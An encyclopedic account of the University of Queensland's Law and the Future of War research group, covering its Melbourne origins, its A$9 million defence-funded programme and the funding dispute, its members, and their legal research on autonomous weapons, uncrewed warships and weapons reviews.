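# The Law and the Future of War research group at the University of Queensland: origins, members and research

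## From Melbourne to Brisbane: how the group was formed, 2013–2019

Law and the Future of War is a research group at the University of Queensland's law school in Brisbane, Australia. Its members study how law applies to new military technology, especially machines that can carry out a military task without a person steering them. Rain Liivoja, an international lawyer born in Estonia, led the group while it received its main funding, which an Australian defence research centre provided between January 2019 and June 2024. In *Law and the Future of War*, the University of Queensland describes the field as the ways in which law "constrains, enables or ignores technological change" where security is at stake. Much of the technology did not exist when states agreed the treaties that govern it, so a good part of the group's work is determining what those treaties require of the people who use it.

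### The legal background

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, is the international rules on how the parties to a war may fight. Anyone planning an attack must distinguish combatants from civilians and aim only at military targets. Even an attack on a military target is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain, and the attacker must take all reasonable precautions to limit that harm.

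*Australia Out of the Loop* (Caldwell 2020), a report from a member organisation of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, argued that no machine could meet these demands without a human in control. For example, a machine programmed to treat anyone holding a gun as a combatant could fire on a child in a war zone who had picked one up from the ground, whereas a soldier might understand the scene and hold fire. Lawyers on the other side usually answer that the rules bind people, so what matters is whether a commander who uses the machine can still comply with them. Much of the disagreement about these weapons arises because one side is asking whether the machine can follow the rules and the other is asking whether the commander can.

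An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. States have not agreed on a definition. Caldwell defined such weapons by their lack of "meaningful human control", which builds the objection to them into the definition. Anyone who thinks a commander keeps control by choosing where and when to activate a weapon will say that the weapon falls outside this definition. A definition based only on function is much broader. The Australian Navy and other forces had for years used highly automated gun turrets that fire at anything nearby, according to Computerworld's *Killer robot campaign defector to 'embed ethics' in autonomous weapons*, and some of those would arguably count.

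Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires each party to determine, before fielding a new weapon, means or method of warfare, whether its use would break international law in some or all circumstances. A means is, roughly, equipment for fighting, and a method is a way of fighting. Lawyers call this check a legal review or weapons review, and each state conducts its own.

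Australia's government has relied heavily on this duty. According to Caldwell, it held that existing law was sufficient and a ban on autonomous weapon systems premature. A contributor to The Strategist, an Australian defence commentary site, pointed out that relying on reviews has a practical weakness, because a system that keeps learning after its approval may come to behave differently from the one the reviewers examined.

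States debate these issues in Geneva, in the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS). The group meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of weapons. Campaigners want the process to produce a new treaty, and Caldwell counted Australia among the handful of states holding one back. Liivoja became a regular participant, and by the time of the war in Ukraine he was travelling to Geneva twice a year to work on legal frameworks for these weapons, according to the University of Queensland's *Shaping the laws of autonomous military systems*.

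### Liivoja and the Melbourne project

Liivoja took his first law degree at the University of Tartu, in Estonia, in 2003. He then moved to the University of Helsinki for a master's in public international law (2004), a licentiate (2009) and a doctorate (2011), according to the Branco Weiss Fellowship's *Rain Liivoja*. He held academic posts at both universities before going to Melbourne, according to his University of Queensland staff profile, *Professor Rain Liivoja*. In December 2026, the profile listed him as professor and deputy dean for research.

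He worked on other legal subjects before weapons. Research Link Australia, a national research database, has abstracts of his 2008 article on when the United Nations Charter overrides other treaties and his 2013 chapter on how the Baltic states prosecuted Soviet-era crimes. His 2017 book is about why, and how far, countries apply their own criminal law to soldiers who commit offences abroad. An interest in armed forces as institutions with their own law connects this work to his later research, and he has kept it up alongside his research on technology.

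Liivoja was working with Tim McCormack, a professor at Melbourne Law School, by 2011 or 2012, when the University of Melbourne gave them a joint grant. From 2013 they and Bob Mathews held a larger grant from the Australian Research Council, a public funder of university research, for a project titled "Emerging Technologies of Warfare as a Challenge to the Law of Armed Conflict". The project was based at the law school's Asia Pacific Centre for Military Law. Tim McFarland was writing his doctorate there as a member of the project team, according to *Tim McFarland* in the International Review of the Red Cross. He later joined Liivoja in Brisbane.

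The grant was small compared with the funding that followed. Research Link Australia lists an untitled A$316,000 award from the same council to Liivoja, running from June 2013 to March 2018. This is probably the same project, although the Branco Weiss Fellowship gives its end date as 2016, because research grants often run past their planned end dates.

Liivoja, Leins and McCormack wrote the chapter *Emerging technologies of warfare* (2016) for the *Routledge Handbook of the Law of Armed Conflict*, which Liivoja and McCormack edited. Around the same time, Liivoja published an essay arguing that international lawyers had examined at length whether existing law could cope with new technology, but had paid little attention to how earlier technology had changed the law, or failed to change it. He blamed a general lack of serious work on the history of the field, and an "origin myth" that its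 practitioners kept repeating. He also warned that scholars disagree about how far technology shapes warfare, which makes it hard to say how any given invention affected the rules.

In February 2015 Liivoja, then a senior lecturer at Melbourne, told the university's student magazine, *Farrago*, that export controls were becoming less effective because so much equipment had both civilian and military uses (*The DIY Killer Robot*, 2015). His example was an online video of a man fitting a submachine gun to a drone. About seven years later he made the same point about Ukrainian forces, who were adapting the kind of drones sold in ordinary electronics shops.

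In 2015, Liivoja also had Defence funding through a research agreement between the Department of Defence and the University of Melbourne. The later partnership in Queensland was much larger.

### Is an enhanced soldier a weapon?

The second strand of research in Melbourne was on military bioscience, which covers drugs, implants and other techniques that enhance or reduce a soldier's abilities. In 2014 Liivoja won a Branco Weiss fellowship, an award for early-career researchers, to study it. He planned to map the relevant law, from the law of armed conflict to public health and environmental law, identify the techniques most likely to strain it, assess each one and propose amendments. That May he sat on a public panel about soldier enhancement at Melbourne Law School. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva-based organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict,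 advertised the panel in *New Technologies and the Future Battlefield* (2014).

*Are Enhanced Warfighters Weapons, Means, or Methods of Warfare?* (2018), a product of the fellowship that the University of Queensland lists among its *Research Papers*, illustrates the method well. In it, Liivoja and Luke Chircop examine the legal consequences of classifying enhanced soldiers in different ways. If an enhanced soldier counts as a weapon, a means or a method of warfare, the state must conduct a legal review under Article 36 before sending that soldier to fight. If the soldier or the enhancement counts as a biological agent, the Biological Weapons Convention may prohibit it outright.

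Liivoja and Chircop rejected the biological-agent argument. They also rejected the claim that an enhanced soldier is a weapon in the ordinary sense, because a person has moral agency, which an instrument of war lacks. A soldier on a stimulant still decides what to do. In their view, a soldier could properly be called a weapon only if some intervention erased that agency, leaving an automaton or a body under remote control.

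Liivoja and Chircop conceded more on means of warfare. According to the Federmann Cyber Security Center's *No More Humans?*, they accepted that a robotically enhanced soldier becomes a means of warfare once integrated, to any extent, with a weapon. That is a large concession, since "to any extent" could cover quite ordinary connections between a body and a machine. In *Merging man and machine*, a 2025 article, Koecke considered an interface that reads a soldier's brain signals and, when the soldier judges a target lawful, turns the signal into a command to fire. Koecke argued that this makes the soldier a means of warfare, and carried out the resulting Article 36 review. Koecke's disagreement with Liivoja and Chircop is smaller than it first appears, because their argument from agency is much stronger for a drugged soldier than for one connected to a machine.

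Liivoja's other bioscience papers had more immediate uses. The law of armed conflict protects military doctors and medics from attack as long as they do only medical work, but armed forces have also asked them to hand out stimulants against fatigue. Liivoja argued in 2018 that enhancing soldiers' performance is not a medical duty, and that medical staff who do it in ways that harm the enemy lose their special protection. He and the neuroscientist Marijn Kroes also examined techniques for altering traumatic memories in soldiers with post-traumatic stress disorder, and concluded that the ethical and legal concerns did not outweigh the likely benefit to patients.

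Liivoja continued this research in Brisbane. In a 2020 paper in the group's series, he considered whether the ban on weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering covers only a weapon's inherent design or also how someone uses it. He preferred the wider reading and used human enhancement as his test case. The same weapon may affect an enhanced body differently from an ordinary one, so in his view it matters what the attacker knows about the effect.

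### Between Melbourne and Queensland

The Program on the Regulation of Emerging Military Technologies was publishing before the Queensland money arrived. McFarland wrote its first briefing paper, *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, in 2018, according to the University of Queensland's publication records. The Program was also involved, with the ICRC and the Asia Pacific Centre for Military Law, in a symposium on international humanitarian law. The university shows the Program's logo among the partners of Law and the Future of War, beside those of Trusted Autonomous Systems and UNSW Canberra, so it was a separate partner with people in common, not an earlier name for the group. It is unclear who set up the Program and who paid for it.

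The date of Liivoja's own move must also be inferred. He was at Melbourne in February 2015 and was an associate professor at Queensland by March 2019. Queensland lists his Branco Weiss funding as starting in 2018, four years after the fellowship began, which suggests that he moved that year and brought the remaining money with him.

No public source gives a date for the founding of Law and the Future of War or the first use of its name. The earliest event that the University of Queensland lists under *Law and the Future of War* is a talk on autonomous naval vessels on 15 October 2019. That entry describes the Queensland speaker only as a research fellow of the law school. An entry for 11 September 2020 gives the group as McFarland's affiliation, but the group may have existed informally for some time before then. The funding that allowed Liivoja to hire can be dated.

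### The A$9 million programme

The money came through Trusted Autonomous Systems, the first of Australia's defence cooperative research centres, which bring companies, universities and the Department of Defence together on shared projects. The government launched the centre in 2017 with A$50 million over seven years, which OpenGov Asia reported as A$8 million a year up to that ceiling. Australian Defence Magazine named the founding members as BAE Systems Australia, the smaller arms company DefendTex, RMIT University and the Department of Defence, and reported that Queensland had won a competition to host the headquarters.

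The centre's purpose was to build things, and BAE Systems, Thales Australia and Lockheed Martin led its first three projects, which covered land, sea and air. The University of Queensland was then only a possible partner. Liivoja later described the centre as supporting the development of "useful gadgets" for Defence, from self-navigating vessels to weapons that work without a person pulling the trigger in real time. He saw the lawyers' job as helping to make sure that these systems met the legal and ethical standards that would justify trusting them.

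On 1 March 2019 the University of Queensland announced the five-year, A$9 million programme in *Ethics meet machines in Australian-first* (2019). The university called it the biggest investment anywhere in understanding the social side of military robotics. Liivoja would lead it jointly with Jai Galliott of UNSW Canberra, the University of New South Wales campus at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Galliott was an ethicist of military technology. His books, listed by the Australian Army Research Centre in *Jai Galliott*, include *Military Robots: Mapping the Moral Landscape* (2016).

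The formal title was the *Programme on the Ethics and Law of Trusted Autonomous Systems*. The University of Queensland's entry for it gives the dates as January 2019 to June 2024, so work formally began two months before the announcement and ended somewhat later than a five-year term would have.

Queensland shared the A$9 million with UNSW Canberra. Computerworld reported that the two universities were putting in A$3.5 million between them, which leaves A$5.5 million from the defence side. This is consistent with the figure of more than A$5 million in SBS Persian's *Australia invests $5 million in military robots AI research*. According to The Canberra Times' *Killer robots spark row between uni defence over academic freedom*, UNSW Canberra had the ethics work, worth A$4 million, and Queensland had the law. That would leave about A$5 million for Queensland, but this is a rough estimate because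 it is unclear how the universities' own contributions were counted in each share.

Besides legal research, the two teams planned to survey Defence personnel about what they expected of robotic colleagues, have lawyers and ethicists work beside engineers while designs could still change, and set up an advisory board for organisations with ethical questions. Galliott gave Computerworld an example of the detail involved: when a tank's vision system picks out a person with a weapon, should it show the crew a percentage for its confidence or a green box? The choice could affect how readily they shoot at whatever the system suggests.

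### The dispute over defence funding

The launch drew immediate criticism, some of it from inside UNSW. Toby Walsh, a professor of artificial intelligence there, told Computerworld that he was "severely disappointed" in his university for spending so much on this part of the problem. He had earlier led 122 AI experts working in Australia in an open letter asking the prime minister to take a stand against lethal autonomous weapons. He argued that such weapons, once they exist, would change the speed and duration of war, carry out any order, however evil, and reach the black market, where terrorists could buy them. Work on the ethics of Australia's own systems does little to address these dangers.

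Mary Wareham, of Human Rights Watch and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, objected on different grounds, calling the research "doomed". She said that the investment implied the government thought ethics and the laws of war could be programmed into machines, but that many AI experts believed this could never be done.

Galliott had once been on her side, signing an open letter for a ban and supporting the Campaign, but he changed his mind in 2015. He now said that a ban was never going to happen, so it was better to work with the people building the technology. Programmers put their own ethics into a system whether they mean to or not, and a project that brought those choices into the open might improve them. Software that recognised ambulances and hospitals and warned soldiers off would be worth having even if it only prevented some lethal accidents. He was less persuasive about the opposition,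 which he dismissed as a very small group of "absolute pacifist peaceniks". Computerworld reported this remark alongside an Ipsos poll in which 59 per cent of Australians surveyed opposed lethal autonomous weapons and 15 per cent supported them.

In the university's announcement, Liivoja said the research would clarify the legal and ethical limits on autonomous systems and look for ways autonomy could improve compliance with the law. He argued that in some high-risk situations a machine might be more reliable than a person, and so save lives.

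This partly answers Wareham's criticism, because working out what the law requires of people who use a machine does not depend on teaching the machine any law. But the university had encouraged her reading by announcing a study that "aims to embed ethics and the law" into defence systems. Galliott's account of human control also gave the critics some support. He said a human would always be somewhere in the loop, but that with robots in autonomous or semi-autonomous mode that person would be "very distant from any effect".

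Caldwell made a political version of the objection in 2020. She called the effort "misguided" and thought it explained why the government wanted to keep its options open, since ministers could say that a ban was premature so long as researchers were trying to program ethics into weapons. Neither Galliott nor Liivoja addressed this in their answers at the launch. The closest thing to a reply is a chapter that Liivoja wrote with Natalia Jevglevskaja for a 2021 book that Galliott co-edited. They observed that people have often called a weapon inhumane while others praised it for reducing suffering, and argued that the GGE on LAWS was focusing on the risks of autonomy and neglecting its possible humanitarian advantages. Their complaint has some merit, although those advantages were then about as hypothetical as the risks.

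There was also the question of whether researchers can be independent of a defence funder. Members of the group disclosed the money. Eve Massingham, who joined the Queensland team, names the source in her Lowy Institute author note and adds that the opinions are her own. UNSW Canberra and Trusted Autonomous Systems ended the university's contract on 12 February 2021, about three years early, in what was officially a mutual decision. The Canberra Times reported that the researchers had objected to what they saw as attempts to control their work and its results. One person familiar with the matter told the newspaper that a formal complaint about academic freedom had been made before the contract ended.

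The newspaper also heard that personalities had clashed and that the team's own findings had caused friction. The researchers had asked trainee officers whether they would deploy alongside robots in a combat mission. Most said they would be unwilling or somewhat unwilling when the robot had lethal force and the greatest autonomy. Because the full cause of the break never became public, the break is weak evidence that Defence suppressed a result. It more strongly suggests that the relationship could fail over control of the research, a risk that neither Walsh nor Wareham had raised in 2019. The Queensland contract survived, and Liivoja's team continued the legal half of the programme.

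## The first team and uncrewed military vehicles, 2019–2022

Liivoja's first three research fellows in Brisbane were Eve Massingham, Simon McKenzie and Tim McFarland. Massingham started in September 2019, and McKenzie had started by mid-October. McFarland had arrived by July 2020, when International Law Reporter's *McFarland* (2020), a notice of his new book, listed him at the University of Queensland. Of the three, only McFarland had worked mainly on autonomous weapons before joining.

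### The three research fellows

McKenzie was a criminal lawyer. According to the University of Queensland's *Dr Simon McKenzie*, he started at a large commercial firm in Melbourne in 2011. He later worked as a researcher at the Supreme Court of Victoria, where he studied how the court managed expert evidence in the Kilmore East bushfire case, the largest class action in the state's history. He also worked at the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for war crimes and other grave offences, assisting the prosecutor's special adviser on the law of armed conflict. He finished a doctorate in international criminal law at Melbourne in 2018. His last job before Queensland was in a Victorian justice department team reforming how the criminal courts deal with family violence.

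McKenzie has since moved to Griffith University, where AcademicJobs, a recruitment site, lists him as a senior lecturer and deputy head of the law school. It is unclear when he moved. His Queensland profile lists publications from 2026 but still calls him a research fellow, which is probably out of date. He and Liivoja still work together, and co-wrote a paper for a conference in Wellington in July 2026 on software that helps armed forces choose targets.

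Massingham had spent most of her career in the Red Cross movement. She graduated from Duntroon, the Australian Army's officer college, as a reservist in 2001 and qualified as a solicitor in 2004. According to the University of Queensland's *Dr Eve Massingham*, she worked at the Australian Red Cross for many years before completing a doctorate at the university in 2016 on the duty of states to respect the Geneva Conventions and ensure that others do. She was then the ICRC's regional legal adviser for East Africa until 2018, and temporarily held the same post for Southern Africa in 2019.

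She left Queensland in August 2022 for the ICRC's arms unit in Geneva, where she worked as a policy adviser until 2023. In 2025 she was the ICRC's legal adviser for the Pacific, and late that year she returned to the Australian Red Cross.

McFarland took degrees in mechanical engineering and economics and worked in information technology before he turned to law. After doing his doctorate as part of Liivoja's Melbourne project, he joined a research group on values in defence technology at UNSW Canberra. He had been writing with Jai Galliott since at least 2016, so he had worked with both leaders of the ethics and law programme before he joined its Queensland half. The University of Queensland's page *Dr Tim McFarland* still lists him as a research fellow, but the publications on it stop in 2023, so it is weak evidence of where he works now.

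### Sea, air and radio

The University of Queensland's list of the group's papers shows that members mostly worked on separate subjects. McKenzie wrote about vessels, Massingham about aircraft and the radio spectrum, and McFarland about weapons and human control. McKenzie and Massingham also wrote together on cyber operations and on how weapons reviews might figure in a war crimes trial. McKenzie wrote alone on whether the Australian forces could use autonomous machines and still comply with workplace safety law.

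The group preferred "uncrewed" to "unmanned", partly because it is gender-neutral and partly because it is more accurate. *Uncrewed military platforms*, a University of Queensland explainer from October 2020, defines a vehicle as uncrewed if nobody on board operates it, so a self-flying medical evacuation aircraft full of patients would qualify. The term covers both remotely steered vehicles and those that steer themselves, and the law is much easier to apply to remotely steered ones. Uncrewed vehicles also vary in size. Sea Hunter, an American vessel for tracking submarines, is 40 metres long and sailed from San Diego to Hawaii and back without a crew in 2019. A Wave Glider is about three metres long and travels at 1.3 knots.

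Massingham's work on aircraft started from the fact that military and civilian aircraft increasingly share the same airspace. Most international civil aviation rules do not bind military aircraft, but some safety rules do. In *Autonomous Military Aircraft and the Importance of Communication*, Massingham (2020) worked out what an autonomous aircraft must be able to communicate to comply with those safety rules in peace and in war. For example, a military aircraft must be able to obey a summons to land, so its designers have to give it a way to receive and act on one.

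Ignoring such rules can be expensive. Germany had already spent money on the Euro Hawk, an uncrewed surveillance aircraft project worth nearly US$800 million, when it cancelled the project. One reason, according to the University of Queensland's *The law when putting autonomous military platforms on a shopping list*, was that the aircraft lacked the collision-avoidance system it needed for clearance to fly in European airspace. The university's *Boeing to build AI military aircraft in Australia* noted that Australian defence safety regulations allowed remotely piloted aircraft to fly over the country but would need amending for autonomous ones.

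The group also studied the radio spectrum, which most uncrewed vehicles depend on. Regulators usually reserve a band of frequencies for one user for years at a time, so a band can sit unused while signals elsewhere interfere with each other. Massingham (2021), in *Automation of the Spectrum, Automation and the Spectrum*, discussed software that would find unused frequencies and reassign them almost immediately. Trusted Autonomous Systems, which was paying for her research, was also funding a project to build such software.

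Her paper identified a legal problem with software that shares out frequencies. The software has to monitor who is transmitting, and Australia's Telecommunications (Interception and Access) Act 1979 prohibits intercepting a communication as it passes over a telecommunications system. If monitoring counts as interception, the software may be unlawful before anyone has used it for a military purpose.

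### Can a vessel with nobody aboard be a warship?

The group's most developed research on vehicles was about the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which states negotiated in the 1970s and early 1980s. Article 29 defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces and carries the external marks of its nationality. An officer commissioned by the government must command it, and it must be "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline". An uncrewed vessel can easily carry the markings, so the argument is about whether it is a ship, whether an officer commands it, and whether it has a crew.

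The Convention gives rights of navigation to "ships" and "vessels" without defining either word. In *When Is a Ship a Ship?*, McKenzie (2020) asked whether the words imply people on board. He favoured an evolutionary interpretation, which allows the general terms of a treaty to cover things its drafters did not foresee. In the working-paper version, he concluded that "ship" is broad enough to cover both remotely controlled and autonomous craft. In February 2024, he explained to general readers in The Conversation's *Australia wants navy boats with lots of weapons but no crew* that states designed the Convention as a constitution for the whole ocean, which is a reason to interpret "ship" broadly.

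RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, disagreed, reading Article 94 as requiring ships to have crews. This objection seems weak, because Article 94 sets out the duties of the state whose flag a ship flies, and a ship is still a ship if that state neglects them. Very small devices are a harder case. The Strategist's *How should the law treat underwater maritime autonomous vehicles?* describes underwater gliders, which rise and sink by changing their ballast and can drift off course in ocean currents. China once seized an American glider.

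The group's first work on command was a short article by Massingham, McKenzie and Liivoja (2020) in *AI and Machine Learning Symposium*. They saw no great difficulty with remote control, since senior commanders are nearly always far from the units they command, and arguably none with a craft that does only what service personnel have programmed it to do. They were much less sure about a craft that learns from its surroundings, and asked whether it would be enough for a member of the armed forces to have supervised the learning.

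They also noticed that Australia, New Zealand and Denmark had included preprogrammed or automated craft in their definitions of military aircraft, while no state seemed to have made the equivalent change for warships. Military aircraft must also be under military command. None of the three countries had set an upper limit on autonomy, and military doctrine contained no detailed discussion of the justification.

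Liivoja, Massingham and McKenzie published a full analysis in 2022, *Command and the Future of Autonomous Military Platforms*. They followed the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out the standard rules for interpreting treaties. They started with the ordinary meaning of "under the command" and found that militaries had understood it in several ways. The surrounding text and the purpose of the treaties did not settle the question, so they turned to the drafting history and to what states had done since. They concluded that a commander need not directly oversee every decision, and that the test is whether the system is fulfilling the commander's intent.

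This test is sensible for a vessel that follows a detailed plan but will be hard to apply to one that learns. Commanders often express their intent in general terms, and a machine might achieve the stated aim in a way the commander would have forbidden. It is also unclear how much failure the test allows. A ship whose sailors disobey one order is still a warship, so presumably one malfunction would not end a vessel's status, but a vessel whose behaviour nobody could predict might never have been under command in this sense.

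Even if the group is right about command, Article 29 still requires a crew. McKenzie thought in 2020 that uncrewed vessels would meet the definition of a ship more easily than that of a warship. In his 2024 article he accepted that, on a plain reading, a vessel without people on board cannot be a warship, but he argued that the definition's history supports treating some of these vessels as warships. The definition goes back to the nineteenth century, when states wanted to separate their own warships from privateers, private vessels licensed to attack enemy shipping. Its purpose was to keep violence at sea under state control, which a navy still does when it controls a vessel from the shore.

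*From technology to law*, an article prompted by Ukraine's sea drones, draws on the same history but reaches the opposite conclusion. It accepts that an officer can command from a distance, because the ordinary meaning of "command" does not require the officer to be in the same place. But it holds that Article 29 "explicitly requires the physical presence of a crew", and so treats an armed drone with nobody aboard as a weapon, similar to a mine or torpedo. "Explicitly" is too strong, since Article 29 does not contain the words "on board". Still, "manned by a crew" is harder to apply to a drone than "under the command". This is especially true of a fully autonomous drone, which may not even have people ashore doing a crew's work, as a remotely controlled boat does.

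State practice is the most likely way to resolve the issue, but there is little of it so far. According to *From technology to law*, a warship's commander and crew need not be physically aboard under either the US Navy's legal handbook or the 2025 Newport Manual, a restatement of the law of naval warfare. Australia classes remote and autonomous craft as "naval vessels", a broader category than warships. Ukraine does not appear to have called its drones warships. In September 2024 the Australian Department of Defence (2024) reported on a workshop in Manila where military lawyers from Australia and the Philippines were still discussing whether a warship needs people on board.

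A good deal depends on the answer:

- A ship may pass through another state's coastal waters if its passage is innocent, meaning that it does not threaten that state's peace or security. A weapon has no such right. Some important sea lanes, such as the Malacca Strait, run very close to the coast.
- Only warships have belligerent rights, which include attacking the enemy, enforcing a blockade, and stopping and searching merchant ships.
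- Warships are immune from the jurisdiction of other states, and an attack on one may entitle its state to use force in self-defence.
- If the vessel is a weapon, the state must carry out a legal review under Article 36 before using it.

McKenzie wrote in 2024 that, on the plain reading, an uncrewed vessel "must stay out of conflict", but this overstates the effect for the smallest craft. A state may fire torpedoes, which are not warships, and could use an explosive drone boat on the same basis. The definition matters much more for vessels like the six "optionally crewed" ones that Australia had just announced, which might patrol or pass through foreign straits on their own. Some of the rights would also be of little use to them, because it is hard to see how a vessel with nobody aboard would search a merchant ship.

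His practical worry was miscalculation, because a government might send uncrewed vessels close to a rival's coast where it would not risk sailors, and the two sides might disagree about what the vessels were entitled to do. He thought an amendment to the Convention was very unlikely, since it would need the agreement of 169 parties. He recommended that states such as Australia publish their legal positions, which helps to form customary law, the unwritten rules that arise from what states do and accept as binding.

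### McFarland on weapons and human control

McFarland studied the weapon itself, whatever carries it. In his 2020 book *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Law of Armed Conflict*, he asked what special limits existing law places on developing, acquiring and using autonomous weapon systems. He declined to argue for or against building them. His main conclusion, quoted in Westphal's review of the book, was that the law presents "no impenetrable barriers" to their development and use.

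McFarland showed only that autonomy alone does not make a weapon illegal. He assumed that the gun or missile itself was lawful, and he did not address human rights law, ethics or strategy. A particular autonomous weapon could still be illegal under the ordinary rules, for instance because nobody can direct it at a specific military target.

This reflects McFarland's argument, in a 2020 working paper for the group, that an autonomous system is not independent of people in any legally relevant sense. He preferred to describe an operation as a collaboration between human and machine, in which the contribution of each varies, and thought it misleading to say that people hand the whole task over.

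In *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks* (2022), McFarland considered how much a person must be able to intervene once an autonomous weapon is operating, assuming the law allows such weapons. McFarland distinguished broad control from direct control. Armed forces exercise broad control through training, weapons reviews, rules of engagement and the vetting of targets. An operator exercises direct control by assessing the target, aiming and pulling the trigger. Autonomous weapons mainly displace direct control, and no treaty specifies how much of it must remain.

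McFarland argued that because the duty of precaution lasts throughout an attack, the people responsible must at least be able to intervene enough to meet it. They need adequate information about the attack and the ability to change what the weapon does when circumstances change. A commander who sends a weapon to a place where civilians might arrive would need either a way to learn of their arrival and call off the attack, or good grounds for thinking that none will come.

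He suggested treating this as risk management rather than as a fixed standard. When software operates a weapon, a person's duty to operate it properly by hand is replaced by a duty to watch for developments that raise the risk of a violation and to respond to them. Some of the risks are specific to autonomy, such as software that fails in conditions its developers never planned for, or a "runaway failure" that nobody can stop. He noted that the law already allows weapons that nobody can control after release, including missiles that cannot be guided in flight and mines that lie unattended for long periods.

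States restricted naval mines by treaty in 1907 because of the danger to shipping, and the treaty requires a drifting contact mine to become harmless within an hour after its user loses control of it. The example of mines therefore also suggests that general rules may not be enough when a weapon acts without supervision.

Many of McFarland's opponents want a specific rule of this sort. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini credit the British organisation Article 36, named after the weapons-review provision, with putting meaningful human control at the centre of the debate. Article 36 argued that international law should require such control over each individual attack. SIPRI (2020), the Stockholm peace research institute, warned that autonomy puts more distance in time, space and understanding between a person's decision to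 use force and its consequences. It wanted people to keep their role in specific attacks however sophisticated the technology became.

On McFarland's account, a weapon that very rarely goes wrong needs less human intervention because there is less risk to manage, while on the other account the need for a human decision stays the same. This is because part of the objection is that people are so far removed from the killing. McFarland has the stronger argument about what the treaties now say. His approach is less useful to a government deciding whether the treaties are adequate, which is what much of the debate in Geneva is about. It also relies on commanders being able to estimate the risks of software that may be very hard to test.

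### Reaching people outside the law school

Most of the group's papers came with a short policy brief, and some of its work was for people who don't usually read law journals. In October 2020, *International Law and Uncrewed Maritime Vehicles* (McKenzie, 2020) provided a flowchart for working out which rules of the sea apply to an uncrewed vessel, since many of them depend on its size. McKenzie also pointed out questions the law did not settle. For example, one safety treaty requires that a person be able to take over a ship's steering immediately in heavy traffic, but it is unclear whether a remote operator would meet this requirement.

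The group launched a podcast the same month, also called Law and the Future of War. Its stated purpose was to explore how new military technology and international law interact, through conversations with experts in technology, law and military affairs. The law school published it until July 2024.

In *The Law of Armed Conflict and New Technology*, an early episode of Law and the Future of War, McKenzie interviewed Liivoja. They began with how international law regulates war at all and the role of pragmatism in its development, then discussed autonomous weapons, human enhancement and cyber operations. The short reading list in the episode notes included Liivoja's essay on technological change and two popular histories of military technology. Speakers appeared in a personal capacity unless they said otherwise, which made it easier for serving officers and officials to take part.

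## New members and the turn to weapons reviews, 2021–2024

By 2022 three new senior research fellows, Lauren Sanders, Damian Copeland and Brendan Walker-Munro, were publishing with the group. Sanders and Copeland were army lawyers, and legal reviews of weapons soon replaced uncrewed vehicles as the group's main subject. The change followed fairly naturally from the earlier work. If autonomy alone does not make a weapon illegal, as McFarland had concluded, then each weapon needs its own review, which Article 36 already requires states to conduct.

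### The later members

Sanders spent twenty years in the Australian Army as a signals officer and legal officer, according to the University of Queensland's *Dr Lauren Sanders*. She served in Iraq, Afghanistan and East Timor, advised on counter-terrorism operations within Australia, and received the Conspicuous Service Cross for her work as command legal officer of Special Operations Command. Her doctorate was on universal jurisdiction, a state's power to try certain grave crimes wherever they took place. At Queensland she also edited the group's podcast. By June 2026 she was an adjunct associate professor at Queensland and a director of both the Justice and Accountability Network Australia and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security (APILS), according to ANU National Security College's *Associate Professor Lauren Sanders CSC*.

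Copeland had been publishing on legal reviews since 2014. His University of Queensland profile describes him as a serving member of the Army Legal Corps who had deployed to Iraq, Afghanistan, East Timor, Cambodia and Somalia. According to *Legal review of autonomous weapons*, an episode of the Law and the Future of War podcast, he worked for the group part-time and was also a director of International Weapons Review, a private legal practice that reviews new weapons. By March 2024 he was a colonel and the Australian Defence Force's Director of Operations and International Law. He was later listed with APILS, and he teaches a private online course on weapons reviews for the HADR Institute.

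It is unclear exactly when the two joined. An article they wrote together in November 2020 describes both only as army legal officers, so they probably joined after that.

Walker-Munro had no military background. He took degrees in molecular biology and neuroscience before law, then worked in investigation and enforcement for regulators of health practitioners, the building industry, liquor and gambling, and business competition. His last job before joining the University of Queensland was at the Australian Taxation Office, where he worked on lawful ways to use data in investigations, according to the university's *Dr Brendan Walker-Munro*. He has since moved to Southern Cross University, which gave him a research award in 2024. In June 2026 he was an associate professor there, working on how universities can protect research from espionage and foreign interference.

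The group also had more junior researchers. Sam Hartridge, a postdoctoral researcher in 2023, studied how AI safety and technical risk standards fit with established legal doctrine. Renato Wolf was first author on the report on the 2024 expert meeting described below, and Rosie Cavdarski on a survey of states' positions on legal reviews. It is unclear what posts, if any, Wolf and Cavdarski held at Queensland. In March 2024 Cavdarski was a law graduate at the Sydney office of Allen & Overy, a commercial law firm.

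Several regular co-authors worked at other institutions. According to Law and the Future of War, Netta Goussac was a special counsel at Lexbridge, an international law practice, and had worked for the ICRC and the Australian government. Jevglevskaja, who wrote a 2022 book on weapons reviews, was a research fellow at the University of New South Wales. Zena Assaad, who wrote with McFarland, Walker-Munro, Sanders and Liivoja at various times, was at the Australian National University. These co-authors did a good deal of the work, and Goussac and Jevglevskaja are named first on the report of the 2023 expert meeting.

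### How a legal review works

No treaty prescribes a method for legal reviews. Copeland set out the usual one in Articles of War's *A Functional Approach* (2024), a post for a blog at the US Military Academy at West Point. It has four steps:

1. The reviewer decides whether the item is a weapon, means or method of warfare at all, using the state's own definition.
2. The reviewer checks whether any rule that binds the state specifically prohibits or restricts it, as the Ottawa Convention prohibits anti-personnel mines.
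3. The reviewer applies the general prohibitions on weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, or that have indiscriminate effects.
4. The state may add limits of its own as a matter of policy.

The reviewer then advises that the weapon is lawful, unlawful, or lawful with restrictions on its use.

A review of this kind considers the weapon's normal or expected use. It does not usually examine the rules on choosing targets, because those depend on the circumstances of each attack and the reviewer assumes that a trained person will follow them. Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, illustrated the difference with a heavy machine gun. The reviewer has to ask whether the weapon can recognise someone who is surrendering if the gun is mounted on a system that fires in self-defence without further human action,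 but not if a soldier fires it.

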